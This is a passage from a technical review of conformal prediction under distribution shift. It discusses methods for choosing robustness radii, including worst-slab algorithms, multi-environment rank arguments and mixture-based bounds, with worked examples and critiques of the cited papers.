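Jin and colleagues studied average effects rather than prediction sets, but their measure can be converted into a radius. Let φ be 1 if a fixed cutoff covers the case and 0 otherwise, and let β be the cutoff's coverage before the conditional shift. If the standardized conditional shift is at most t, coverage falls by at most about t√(β(1 − β)). This is the loss under g at a chi-squared radius of t². If the inputs differ by t = 0.2 standard deviations, the conditional radius would be 0.04 and the level at α = 0.1 would be 0.945.

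I would treat this only as a starting value. Ordinary prediction has no randomized treatment, so there is no longer a reason for the conditional shift to be the smaller of the two shifts. With many uncorrelated inputs, the random model then makes the two shifts equally large on average, and the loss of coverage exceeds the allowance for up to about one in six targets. Multiplying t by 1.64 reduces this to about one in twenty. In the example, the radius then becomes 0.108 and the level becomes 0.962.

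These proportions also depend on the shift being random. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where experimenters try to keep conditions the same. They exclude cases such as a study of students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people.

A change in the labelling rule breaks the assumption completely. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease while its patients stay the same. With 1,000 records from before and 1,000 from after, sampling noise alone gives t ≈ 0.045, so the radius is 0.002 and the level is 0.913. If the new definition changes the diagnosis of 15% of patients, and their prediction sets contained only the old diagnosis, coverage falls to about 76%, and this drop can't be detected from the input shift.

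### Using the scores of all possible labels

In classification, one can compute the score of every possible label for an unlabelled input, and the true label's score must be one of them. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos use this to place the unknown target score distribution between two known ones, a lower one built from the smallest score for each input and an upper one built from the largest.

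These limits always hold, but they are too wide to guarantee coverage with useful prediction sets. A 90% guarantee would require a cutoff at or above every label's score for 90% of the target inputs, so the sets for those inputs would contain every label.

Correia and Louizos therefore use the two distributions instead to derive an upper bound on the coverage gap, averaged over all values of α, and choose weights for the calibration cases that make this bound small. They also try a narrower pair of distributions. One draws each label from the model's own probabilities, as if these were correct, and the other draws it uniformly. The true score distribution need not lie between these two, though it did in most of their experiments.

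The experiments used 300 labelled calibration cases and 300 unlabelled target cases, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives average coverage and, in brackets, the average number of labels per prediction set. ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted photographs at severities from 1 to 5, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs with natural shifts.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Estimated input ratio | Smallest and largest scores | Model and uniform labels | Optimum |
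|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% (24) | 80.3% (26) | 85.2% (38) | 88.2% (46) | 90.0% (52) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% (3) | 84.0% (5) | 92.7% (18) | 94.8% (29) | 89.8% (11) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% (3) | 71.7% (13) | 89.4% (72) | 93.5% (123) | 89.9% (80) |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% (3) | 48.2% (29) | 74.7% (151) | 84.0% (266) | 89.7% (339) |

Both versions recover much of the lost coverage without a radius, and they did about as well when Correia and Louizos also changed the class frequencies. But the user can't tell from unlabelled data whether coverage is 75% or 95%. At severity 1, the second version returned nearly three times as many labels as necessary. Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift first, because without one the weights can make the sets worse.

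The narrower pair fails when the model is worse than random guessing on the target. Suppose there are two labels and the model always gives one of them a probability of 0.95. That label is correct 95% of the time in the calibration distribution and in one target, but only 30% of the time in a second target with the same inputs. Uniform guessing would be right half the time, so the second target's scores are worse than the supposed upper limit.

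The method receives identical data from both targets, so it must return the same weights. If the sets contain one label, coverage is 95% on the first target and 30% on the second. If they contain both labels, coverage is 100%, but the sets don't narrow down the label. Ten labelled cases would almost always be enough to tell the two targets apart.

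## Setting the radius from variation inside the calibration data

Sometimes a user has to build the prediction sets before seeing any target cases. The calibration data show how coverage varies from one part of the data to another, though not how the target data will differ. Prediction sets that contain the true outcome for 95% of patients overall might do so for 97% of younger patients and 86% of the oldest, so coverage would fall at a hospital with more old patients.

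Cauchois and colleagues use variation within the calibration data to choose the radius. They argue that this variation suggests how much to expect later, and that future data could differ from today's data as much as today's subgroups differ from the whole.

They turn this idea into two algorithms. Both look for subgroups that the prediction set covers badly, raise the threshold until the set covers them well, and then compute the radius that would have given the same threshold.

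### Subgroups as a model of future shifts

Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a population, and an ordinary set covers 97%, 94% and 86% of them, respectively, for an overall coverage of 95%. If the largest and smallest groups swap shares, coverage falls to 89.5%. A set that covered at least 95% of every group would keep at least 95% coverage under any mix, because overall coverage is a weighted average of the groups' coverages.

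This holds as long as the groups' shares change but the cases within each group do not. Cauchois and colleagues expect rarer groups to have higher scores than average when a model is trained to minimize its average error, because errors on a rare group add little to that average.

Most datasets don't record the groups that matter, so the algorithms search for them among regions of the input space. The worst-subgroup coverage of a prediction set C is its lowest coverage on any region that holds at least a share δ of the calibration distribution:

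WC(C, δ) = the smallest P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ R) over all regions R with P(X ∈ R) ≥ δ

Without the minimum size δ, a region could shrink to a single missed case and have zero coverage. The regions are usually slabs, each containing all inputs between two parallel planes, {x : a ≤ v·x ≤ b}, where v is perpendicular to the planes. For patients described by age and blood pressure, one slab contains everyone aged 60 to 75, and another contains everyone whose weighted sum of the two measurements lies in some range.

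Worst-slab coverage comes from *Knowing what you know* (2020), an earlier paper by Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi. They used it there only to compare prediction sets, and computed it along 1,000 random directions.

### Algorithm 1: sampling directions

Finding the worst slab over all directions at once is hard when there are many input features. Along a single direction it is easy, so Algorithm 1 samples directions and settles for covering most of them:

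1. Draw k random directions from a distribution that represents plausible shifts, for example the uniform distribution over all directions.
2. Along each direction v, sort the calibration cases by v·x. A slab is then an unbroken run of cases in this order. Find the run of at least δn cases with the lowest coverage.
3. Raise the threshold until even the worst run has coverage of at least 1 − α. The worst run can change as the threshold rises, so each new threshold needs a new search.
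4. Take the lowest threshold that is high enough for a share 1 − α_v of the directions. With α_v = 0.05, the algorithm gives up on the worst 5% of them.
5. Find the share β of calibration scores at or below this threshold, and report the radius whose inflated level is β.

For chi-squared, the last step uses the required-radius formula from earlier, ρ = (β − (1 − α))²/(β(1 − β)).

For example, suppose a regression has one input, uniform between 0 and 1, and the model's errors are normal with standard deviation 1 for inputs below 2/3 and 1.2 above. With α = 0.05, the ordinary threshold is about 2.10 and covers only 92% of the noisier third. If δ = 1/3, this third is the worst slab, and covering 95% of it requires a threshold of 1.96 × 1.2, or about 2.35. That threshold covers 97.1% of all calibration cases, so the algorithm returns a chi-squared radius of about 0.015.

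### What the radius measures

The algorithm chose the threshold first and then found the radius that matches it, so the radius of 0.015 is not an estimate of how far the target distribution will move. Using KL or total variation instead would change the radius but leave the threshold and the prediction sets the same.

In the notation introduced earlier, 0.015 is the required radius for a target consisting only of the noisier third. It also doesn't measure the distance to this worst subgroup, since the target's data-level chi-squared divergence is 2, about 130 times as large. The algorithm built the set to cover this target, so the coverage doesn't depend on the target lying within 0.015 of the calibration distribution.

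The radius also guarantees 95% coverage under any other shift whose score-level divergence is at most 0.015, even if the labelling rule changes. For larger shifts, the guarantee drops to the coverage floor. At a true divergence of 0.1, coverage could fall to about 91.8%.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) compares its online method with the method of Cauchois and colleagues, and likewise notes that their setting provides no data for estimating the size of the shift.

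### Subgroups and balls

Using a subgroup's divergence directly as the radius avoids the search but can require a large calibration sample. A target restricted to a share δ of the calibration distribution has a chi-squared divergence of (1 − δ)/δ, which is 2 for δ = 1/3. With α = 0.05, a radius of 2 requires an inflated level of 0.9988, and the threshold is finite only if the calibration sample has at least 838 cases.

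That level is far higher than the subgroups need. If a share 1 − β of all cases lies above the threshold, the worst possible subgroup contains all of them, and they make up a share (1 − β)/δ of it. Keeping this share at or below α requires

β = 1 − αδ

With α = 0.05 and δ = 1/3, the level is 0.9833. This is high enough to give at least 95% coverage in every subgroup that holds at least a third of the cases, whatever its shape. Algorithm 1 considers only some of these subgroups, the slabs in most directions, so it never needs a higher level.

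The two levels differ because restricting the population to one third can at most triple the share of any kind of case, while the ball of radius 2 also contains distributions in which the cases above the 0.9988 level become 42 times as common. With normal errors, the 0.9833 level widens the ordinary 95% interval by about 22%, and the 0.9988 level by about 65%.

The formula for β also limits how much the data can influence the result. The level can't fall below 1 − α, because the whole dataset counts as one wide slab, and it can't rise above 1 − αδ. With 1,000 calibration scores, α = 0.05 and δ = 1/3, Algorithm 1 must put the threshold within the range from the 950th to the 984th score. The table shows how the upper limit depends on δ for α = 0.05, ignoring rounding.

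| Smallest subgroup δ | Divergence of such a subgroup | Highest possible level | Matching chi-squared radius | Level for the whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.9750 | 0.026 | 0.9977 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.9833 | 0.068 | 0.9988 |
| 1/5 | 4 | 0.9900 | 0.162 | 0.9994 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 0.9950 | 0.407 | 0.9997 |

Choosing δ = 1/3 therefore limits the radius to at most 0.068 before the user has looked at any data, while δ = 1/10 allows a radius six times as large. Cauchois and colleagues used 1/3 in their synthetic experiment. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026), which uses worst-slab coverage to evaluate prediction sets, takes slabs with about 20% of the data, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either value.

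### The guarantee for Algorithm 1

Theorem 2 of Cauchois and colleagues shows that Algorithm 1 works on the calibration distribution, not just on the calibration sample. Let V be the VC dimension of the slabs, a measure of how flexible a family of regions is, which grows in proportion to the number of features. For any t > 0, define

α⁺ = α + c√((V log n + t)/(δn)) and δ⁺ = δ + c√((V log n + t)/n)

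where c is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the set then has coverage of at least 1 − α⁺ on every slab holding a share δ⁺ or more, for at least a share 1 − α_v − c√((1 + t)/k) of directions. As n and k grow, the extra terms vanish and leave the intended guarantee.

If the scores have a continuous distribution, the theorem also limits overcoverage. For at least roughly a fraction α_v of directions, coverage on the worst slab is not much above 1 − α, so the algorithm doesn't raise the threshold far beyond what is needed to meet its criterion.

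The theorem describes how the error shrinks, but it doesn't specify c or give a usable margin for a particular sample. With 5,000 cases, V = 10, δ = 1/3 and t = 3, the allowance in α⁺ is 0.23c, so even with c = 1 the guaranteed coverage would be about 72% for a target of 95%. The theorem also covers only slabs of the calibration distribution and gives no probability that the future target will resemble one of them.

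Sampling directions is also less effective when there are many features. Suppose coverage gets worse along one direction. The cosine of the angle between this direction and a random one measures how closely they align, and it equals 1 when they coincide. With ten features, 95% of random directions have a cosine below 0.60 in absolute value. With 3,072 features, the number of pixel values in a 32 × 32 colour image, 95% are below 0.035. Almost none of the sampled slabs then isolate the difficult cases, and the few that do are likely to be among the 5% that the algorithm excludes.

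### Algorithm 2: finding one bad direction

Algorithm 2 tries to find the harmful direction directly. It splits the calibration sample in two and works as follows:

1. On the first part, fit a linear regression that predicts the nonconformity score from the inputs. Its coefficients form a direction v̂ in which the scores tend to rise.
2. On the second part, find the lowest threshold at which every slab along v̂ that holds at least a share δ of the cases has coverage of at least 1 − α.
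3. Convert the threshold to a radius as in Algorithm 1.

This takes one regression instead of thousands of searches, so it is usually much faster. Users should centre the inputs first, because Cauchois and colleagues write the regression without an intercept. Otherwise the direction can tilt towards the average input even if the scores don't depend on the inputs.

Theorem 2 applies to slabs along the direction that the regression found. To extend the guarantee to all directions, Cauchois and colleagues need much stronger assumptions, which they state for half-spaces, the regions on one side of a single plane:

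- There is one worst direction v*. Scores get larger as one moves further along it, and no half-space in another direction that holds at least as many cases has larger scores.
- As the sample grows, the score function settles down to a fixed one and the estimated direction v̂ converges to v*.
- The scores and the positions of the inputs along every direction have continuous distributions.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 3 shows that the worst coverage over all half-spaces holding a share δ or more is at least 1 − α in the limit. If the scores are also distinct with probability approaching one, the worst coverage converges to exactly 1 − α.

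The assumption of a single worst direction holds, for example, when the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the model predicts the mean correctly, and the noise grows steadily along one direction. Cauchois and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the scores, linear regression on the whole population finds the worst direction if one exists and the inputs are symmetric in all directions after rescaling.

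The regression can fail when the noise is large at both ends of a feature and small in the middle, as it might be for age in a model trained mostly on middle-aged patients. If the feature is symmetric, its correlation with the score is zero. Its regression coefficient then reflects only sampling error, and Algorithm 2 may search along an irrelevant direction. Algorithm 1 could still find a bad slab at either end if it sampled a direction close to this feature.

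### The synthetic experiment

Cauchois and colleagues first tested Algorithm 1 in 2020 on a regression with ten independent standard normal inputs. The calibration and target samples had 5,000 cases each. In the target distribution, the mean of the first input was 2 instead of 0, while the true relationship between the inputs and the response stayed the same. They aimed for 95% coverage, used 5,000 directions, δ = 1/3 and α_v = 0.05, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

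They also varied how wrong the model was by moving its coefficients from the true vector θ₀ (t = 0) to an unrelated vector θ₁ at right angles to it (t = 1). With the correct model, the ordinary set should keep its 95% coverage despite the shift, as in the earlier example with ten features. The robust sets were only slightly larger. With a wrong model, ordinary coverage fell substantially as t grew, while the robust sets had proper coverage over what Cauchois and colleagues call a reasonably wide range of t. At the same average size, the robust sets also covered more than the ordinary ones.

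The data-level chi-squared divergence of this shift is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, but Algorithm 1 can't return a radius above 0.068 with these settings. The success therefore depends on how the shift affects the scores. In an unfavourable version of the experiment, the true model uses only the first input and the wrong model uses only the second. At t = 1, the ordinary interval then covers about 79% of the target, and the interval at 0.9833, the highest level Algorithm 1 can choose, covers only about 89%.

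### The new image test sets

The image experiments are closer to real deployment because the shifts arose when other researchers collected new test images. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 70% of each original dataset and calibrated on the other 30%, using the negative log-probability of the true label as the score. They tested on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, 10,000 new ImageNet images and 50,000 additional MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 20 random splits of the data for each.

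Besides the two algorithms, they tried a version of Algorithm 2 that replaces the regression with a support vector machine classifier, which separates the higher-scoring half of the cases from the rest. The searches in these experiments used half-spaces instead of slabs.

Ordinary coverage on the new images was 88% instead of 95% for CIFAR-10 and 80% instead of 90% for ImageNet. It also missed the 95% target on MNIST, where Cauchois and colleagues expected a smaller failure because accuracy had dropped less on the new digits. All three ways of setting the radius raised coverage on all three datasets, by similar amounts. Cauchois and colleagues report that the robust sets were not substantially larger than the ordinary ones, even for ImageNet with its many classes. They show the MNIST coverage and all the set sizes only in charts.

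They find the agreement between the three methods notable because each assumes a structure that the new test sets probably don't have. The limits on the threshold may explain part of the agreement. With α = 0.05 and δ = 1/3, for instance, every method's level has to fall between 0.95 and 0.9833, so the results can't differ much.

The shifts were also small enough to suit the method. Missed cases became 2.4 times as common on the new CIFAR-10 images and twice as common on the new ImageNet images. If cases with even higher scores became more common by the same factors, the required levels would be about 0.979 and 0.95, which are below the maximum levels of 0.983 and 0.967 that a minimum subgroup of one third allows. The same δ would not have been enough for a shift that made missed cases five times as common.

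The chosen radii were useful in these experiments, which cover only three datasets whose new versions closely resemble the originals. Always raising the level from 0.95 to 0.98 might have worked just as well on CIFAR-10. The experiments therefore don't show that variation within a dataset generally predicts how much the next dataset will differ.

### Later evidence

Few studies after 2020 seem to have tested the two algorithms as ways of setting a radius. The UCI experiment in the same paper used a fixed radius, and Ai and Ren's 2024 comparison set the radius by other means.

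Worst-slab coverage has had more influence as a diagnostic. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026), for example, still compares it with its own measure of how unevenly a set covers different inputs. Research on the diagnostic has also found a problem that affects the radius.

The lowest coverage among many slabs tends to be too low by chance. Without enough test data, worst-slab coverage exaggerates differences between subgroups and can make a set with even coverage look faulty (*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, 2025). *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) attributes this bias to selecting the slab and measuring its coverage on the same data. Using separate parts of the data for the two steps removes the bias, but the paper still relies mainly on the biased version because it is better at revealing possible problems.

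Algorithm 1 uses the same cases for both purposes. Algorithm 2 finds the direction on separate data but then selects and measures the slabs on the same cases. With 5,000 calibration cases, the estimated coverage of a slab holding a third of them has a standard error of about half a percentage point at 95% coverage. With 300 cases, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the worst of many slabs can look several points below target even if all subgroups are equally difficult. Both algorithms therefore tend to return larger radii for smaller samples, although the future shift doesn't depend on the sample size.

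The error is on the cautious side, since it makes the sets larger. A user can measure it by randomly shuffling the scores among the inputs and running the algorithm again. Shuffling removes any real link between inputs and scores, so the new radius comes from chance alone. If the new radius is close to the original, the data contain little evidence that some subgroups are harder than others.

### Limits of the method

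Cauchois and colleagues describe their approach as well motivated but heuristic. Instead of ρ, the user has to choose δ, α_v, the distribution of directions and the shape of the regions. The units of the features also matter, because a feature with much larger values than the others dominates the position of a case along most random directions, so the algorithm mostly examines slabs of that feature. Putting all features on the same scale avoids this, but is also a choice about which shifts are plausible.

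These choices are still easier to discuss than a divergence. A doctor may have no opinion on whether 0.068 is a reasonable radius, but can probably say whether the next hospital might treat only the kind of patients who now make up a third of the total. Cauchois and colleagues also mention directions that deserve special attention, such as time or protected attributes like ethnicity. When the user knows what is likely to change, searching along a few such directions makes more sense than sampling thousands at random.

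The method can't protect reliably against a shift unlike anything in the calibration data. If a hospital calibrates only on adults, no slab shows how badly the model does on children. If a disease is redefined after calibration, the labels in every slab still follow the old definition. The radius allows for a small shift of any kind, but its size is based on differences among the calibration cases, so it may be too small for changes like these.

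In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) calibrated a method that includes every class whose estimated probability exceeds a cutoff. The target was 90% coverage, but the method covered only 38% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the objects in the original photographs. With α = 0.1 and δ = 1/3, the highest level Algorithm 1 could have chosen is 0.967. If the scores of the missed drawings were distributed like those of the missed photographs, a third of those drawings' scores would still lie above the new threshold, and coverage would be about 79%. The drawings' scores could easily be higher, which would make coverage even lower.

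Yilmaz and Heckel make two objections to worst-case calibration. They doubt that mathematical models of shift accurately describe natural changes, even one as mild as the change from ImageNet to its new test set. They also consider the prediction sets too conservative when the target is easier than the worst case. The ImageNet results above weaken the first objection for that shift, because the robust sets did improve coverage there. The second objection applies to any positive radius.

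Variation inside the calibration data can also be a misleading guide to the shift at deployment. Suppose one team removes blurred images and unusual patients before calibration, while another keeps them. The cleaned dataset has fewer difficult subgroups, so it will tend to give a smaller radius. But if both teams deploy their models on unfiltered cases, the first team faces the larger shift. The method is more convincing when the calibration data were collected broadly and deployment changes only the mix of cases. If the records also show which hospital or year each case came from, differences between those groups are better evidence than differences between slabs.

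## Bounding the radius from several environments

Records often include the hospital, camera or year each case came from. Each source is an environment with its own distribution, and the differences between environments are shifts that have occurred. Because the environments are already labelled, no algorithm has to search for them, as it would for unlabelled subgroups. The obvious way to get a radius from these differences is to choose a reference, measure how far each environment is from it, and take the largest value.

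Suppose a developer calibrates a model at one large hospital and also has labelled data from five others. For each of the five, the table shows where that hospital's 90% score quantile falls in the reference distribution. The last column gives the chi-squared radius required for 90% coverage.

| Hospital | Level of its 90% quantile in the reference | Required radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0 |
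| B | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.014 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.053 |

The largest radius is 0.053, which gives an inflated level of 0.95. The resulting set covers at least 90% of cases at all five hospitals. The developer could also use the full divergences between the score distributions, which are at least as large and also give protection at other values of α.

Computing required radii first does not change the final threshold. The 0.95 level gives a threshold equal to hospital E's own 90% quantile, so the developer could have computed each hospital's threshold and used the highest one. For this reason, some of the methods below work with the thresholds directly.

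### The rank argument

The five radii describe five known hospitals. To say anything about a sixth, the developer needs an assumption that connects it to the other five. The usual assumption is that the environments are exchangeable, as they would be if someone had drawn all six hospitals at random from one national list.

The counting argument behind split conformal prediction then applies to whole environments instead of single cases. The new hospital's radius is equally likely to take any rank among the six, so it is the largest with probability at most 1/6. In general, a new environment's radius is no larger than the largest of K earlier radii with probability at least K/(K + 1). This lower bound is 83% for 5 environments, 90% for 9 and 95% for 19. With 39 environments, the developer can use the second-largest radius and still have 95%.

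A robust set has coverage of at least 1 − α when the new environment lies within the radius. If the reference sample is independent of the other environments, overall coverage is therefore at least

(1 − α) × K/(K + 1)

With α = 0.1 and K = 5, this floor is 0.75. Lowering α can't raise it to 0.90, because the floor would be only 0.83 even if the set never missed inside the radius. With 19 environments, the developer can restore the floor to 0.90 by building the set for 94.7% coverage. For required radii, these figures also ignore the sampling error in the threshold.

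The floor of 0.75 assumes that coverage drops to zero if the new hospital falls outside the radius, which is very pessimistic. If the developer could also justify the claim that no hospital's chi-squared divergence exceeds 0.2, coverage outside the radius would still be at least 85%, and the overall floor would be about 89%. But the data from the five hospitals can't establish such an outer limit.

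All these probabilities are averages over possible draws of the environments. Once the developer has five hospitals, the share of future hospitals whose radius is no larger than the largest of the five is fixed but unknown. If the radii have a continuous distribution, this share is below 70% in about one in six draws of five hospitals. To be 95% confident that the largest radius covers at least 95% of future environments, the developer needs 59 environments.

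### Choosing the reference beforehand

The rank argument treats all K + 1 environments alike, so the reference must not depend on any of them. A common procedure violates this requirement because it compares each environment with a pool of the others. Each of the five radii is then measured from a different pool of four hospitals, while the new hospital's radius is measured from the pool of all five. Adding a hospital to a pool can move the pool closer to the new hospital or further from it, so the new hospital's radius is no longer equally likely to take each rank.

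The model must also come from other data. If the developer trained it on the five hospitals, scores there will tend to be lower than at a sixth, and the five radii will be too small. The developer can avoid both problems by using some environments to train the model and define the reference, and keeping the rest for measuring radii. With few environments, this split noticeably lowers the probability, for example from 6/7 to 3/4 when three of six are kept for measuring radii.

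### Errors in the individual radii

The developer has to estimate each radius from a sample. Suppose an estimation method gives an upper limit that is too low with probability at most η for any given environment. Only the environment with the largest true radius matters here, because the guarantee holds as long as that one limit is high enough. The probability of staying within the largest estimated radius is therefore at least

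K/(K + 1) − η

and not K/(K + 1) − Kη, as one might fear. With five environments and η = 0.05, the probability is 78% and the coverage floor is about 0.70.

As with a single target sample, an upper limit exists for the required radius but not, in general, for KL or chi-squared divergences. With 200 labelled cases from a hospital, the 188th smallest score lies at or above the hospital's true 90% quantile with 95% confidence. The developer looks up the level of that score in the reference distribution and converts it to a radius. Using an upper limit makes the radius larger. Even if a hospital has exactly the reference distribution, its 188th score typically falls near the 93.5% level, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.02. The largest of five such limits will usually be higher.

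### Environments that are not exchangeable

If the environments are not exchangeable, the largest observed radius gives no guarantee about the next one. For example, if the environments are years and the population drifts steadily away from the calibration year, next year's radius will exceed all earlier ones. The true probability of staying within the maximum is then zero, not 83%. Measuring each year against the one before and recalibrating annually would help if the yearly changes are roughly exchangeable.

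Selection can cause the same failure less visibly. Hospitals that share data for research may have better equipment and cleaner records than those that don't. If so, the radii from five hospitals that share data are weak evidence about the radius for a sixth that doesn't. The developer can't detect this problem from the five radii and has to judge it from how the data were collected.

### A ball around every mixture

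Zou and Liu protect every target within ρ of some mixture of the sources, rather than measuring distances from one reference. A mixture draws from each source with a fixed probability, and these probabilities can take any values. Their method doesn't require the environments to be exchangeable.

If three hospitals differ only in their share of difficult cases (5%, 15% and 30%), a new hospital with 20% is a mixture of them, so its distance from the set of mixtures is zero. A hospital with 40% is not a mixture of them. Its chi-squared divergence is about 0.048 from the nearest mixture, 0.39 from an equal pool of the three and 2.6 from the hospital with 5%. The choice of reference therefore changes the radius by a factor of more than 50.

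There are infinitely many mixtures, but the worst one is easy to find. For each source i, let F_i(s) be the share of its scores at or below s. The coverage of a mixture at a cut s is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't be lower than

F_min(s) = the smallest of F_1(s), …, F_d(s)

Zou and Liu prove that the largest (1 − α)-quantile over all distributions within ρ of a mixture is the quantile of this lowest curve at the inflated level g⁻¹(1 − α). This equals the highest of the individual sources' thresholds at that level. With ρ = 0, the set covers at least 1 − α of every source and every mixture.

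The user still has to supply ρ, which now measures how far the target can lie from the nearest mixture. Leaving out each environment in turn gives a valid rank argument here, provided the model comes from other data. The radius for each of the K environments is its divergence from the nearest mixture of the other K − 1. Including the new environment in those mixtures could shrink these radii but not increase them, so they are at least as large as they would be in a comparison that treated all K + 1 environments alike. The new environment therefore lies within the largest radius of its nearest mixture with probability at least K/(K + 1), as before.

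In the example, the three left-out radii are 0.078, 0 and 0.176. The hospital with 40% difficult cases lies well within the largest radius. But three environments guarantee only a 75% probability that a new hospital will lie within it, and the calculation again assumes that the divergences are known exactly.

### The finite-sample correction

With samples instead of known distributions, Zou and Liu cut the lowest empirical curve at a higher level. If source i has m_i cases, the level is

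ε + g⁻¹( (1 − α) / (1 − 2 Σ exp(−2 m_i ε²)) )

Here ε allows for the gap between each empirical curve and the true one, and the denominator allows for the chance that some gap exceeds ε. The user picks the ε that gives the lowest level.

This correction is large. With 5 sources of 1,000 cases each, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0, the best ε is about 0.062, which raises the level from 0.90 to about 0.966. The method then takes the 967th smallest score in each source and uses the highest of the five. With a chi-squared radius of 0.05, no value of ε keeps the level at or below 1, so the prediction set contains every label. With these sample sizes, the largest usable radius is about 0.02, and a radius of 0.05 would need roughly 1,700 cases per source.

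A much smaller correction gives the same guarantee. For a single source, Cauchois and colleagues correct the rank and then use the convexity of g. Their argument extends to several sources:

1. In each source, find the cut that the single-source method would use, and take the highest of these cuts.
2. The highest cut is at least as high as each source's own, so its average coverage on every source is at least what the single-source argument promises.
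3. Coverage on a mixture is a weighted average over the sources, so the same bound holds for it.
4. Since g is convex and nondecreasing, applying it to this bound gives coverage of at least 1 − α on every target within ρ of the mixture.

In the example, this puts the cut at the 901st score of each source when ρ = 0 and at the 951st when ρ = 0.05. Zou and Liu state that the earlier proof can't be used because cases from different sources are not exchangeable. The four steps need exchangeability only within each source.

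### The argument against pooling

Zou and Liu reject the simpler alternative of pooling all the sources and putting a ball around the pool. They calculate that a source with weight λ_i in the pool has a KL divergence of log(1/λ_i) from it. With five equally weighted sources, this is log 5, or about 1.61, so a ball with any smaller radius would fail to cover even the sources themselves. The problem would get worse with more sources.

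The calculation overstates the divergence. It treats the name of the source as part of each case, so that two hospitals differ completely even if their patients and diagnoses follow the same distribution. Without the name, the data-processing inequality gives

KL(source i ‖ pool) ≤ log(1/λ_i)

with equality only if source i doesn't overlap with the others. For the three hospitals with 5%, 15% and 30% difficult cases, the bound is log 3, or about 1.10, but the largest actual divergence from an equal pool is 0.064. A KL radius of 0.065 around the pool would therefore include all three.

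Zou and Liu are still right that coverage can be too low on one source when the pool is uncorrected. With five equal sources and 90% coverage on the pool, all the misses could come from one source, which would then have only 50% coverage. A pooled level of 0.98 prevents this, because misses are then at most 2% of the pool and so at most 10% of any one source. By contrast, using log 5 as a KL radius would require about 250 million pooled scores before the threshold became finite. Pooling is therefore workable if the user raises the level specifically to cover each source, but the highest of the individual source thresholds achieves the same coverage and is never higher than the pooled threshold.

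### Simulations with a known shift

Zou and Liu tested their method on linear regressions with normal noise, using 1,000 runs and values of α from 0.05 to 0.3. In one experiment, the target had the same inputs as a single source but a different noise level. In the other, two sources had the same noise level but different average inputs, and the target had an equal mixture of their inputs and a different noise level. Ordinary conformal sets fell below the desired coverage in both experiments, while the corrected sets stayed above it.

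These results confirm the theorem in a setting that satisfies its assumptions, but they only lightly test the use of several sources. With a well-fitted model, the scores are mostly noise, and both sources had the same noise, so their score curves would have been almost identical.

They used no real data because they didn't know how to set ρ for it. They defend this by pointing out that work on adversarial robustness and distributionally robust optimization also gives guarantees that hold only within a stated radius. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help a user choose ρ.

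### Calibrating across environments without a radius

If the environments are exchangeable, the user can calibrate on them directly. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, aim for sets that cover at least a share 1 − α of the cases in a new environment, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their split method works as follows:

1. Divide the environments at random into two groups, and train the model on the first.
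2. In each environment of the second group, find the threshold that ordinary split conformal prediction would use for coverage 1 − α.
3. With K environments in the second group, sort their thresholds and take the one at rank ⌈(1 − δ)(K + 1)⌉.

With 19 environments and δ = 0.1, this is the 18th smallest threshold. With δ = 1/(K + 1), it is the highest. The largest required radius produces the same threshold, unless the reference threshold is higher. The probability is also the same, so using the radius adds no assurance in this case. The threshold is finite only if K is at least 1/δ − 1, which means at least 9 environments for δ = 0.1 and 19 for δ = 0.05.

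Setting half the environments aside for training is wasteful when there are few, so Duchi and colleagues also propose a leave-one-out version. For each environment, it trains a model on all the others and uses that model to compute the environment's threshold. It then takes the threshold at the same rank as before. The interval for a new case runs from the models' lowest prediction minus this threshold to their highest prediction plus the threshold. In their experiments, the intervals no longer reached the intended coverage when suitable quantiles replaced the lowest and highest predictions, although using these extremes looks overcautious.

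They tested both versions on real data, including a task to predict the concentration of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, from currents measured with 15 electrodes. Each electrode was an environment with about 20,000 observations. They used 5 electrodes for fitting and calibration and the other 10 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Both versions had valid coverage, and the leave-one-out intervals were shorter. But when they varied α, they had to set δ to 0.33, because with smaller values every interval covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. The 100,000 or so observations used for fitting and calibration came from only 5 electrodes, too few to support a stronger claim about a new electrode.

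The other task was to identify animals in photographs from 219 camera traps, with an average of 874 images per trap and 57 possible labels. With 50 traps for fitting and calibration, the split version did better than the leave-one-out version. In both tasks, Duchi and colleagues chose the test environments at random, so the environments were exchangeable by design. A conservation group that puts its next cameras in a different kind of forest would not have this guarantee.

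A single unusual environment can determine the threshold when δ is small. Duchi and colleagues reduce this effect with a few labelled cases from the new environment. They divide each environment's threshold by a measure of its typical large errors, take the rescaled threshold at the chosen rank, and multiply it by the same measure for the new environment. This makes the prediction sets smaller for an ordinary new environment but keeps them large for a difficult one.

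### Average coverage in a new environment

A weaker goal is 1 − α coverage for one case from a new environment, averaged over environments. This allows coverage to be very low in some environments if it is high enough in the rest. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) compare several ways to achieve this average coverage. The simplest is to draw one case at random from each environment. These cases are exchangeable with a case from the new environment, so ordinary conformal prediction applies.

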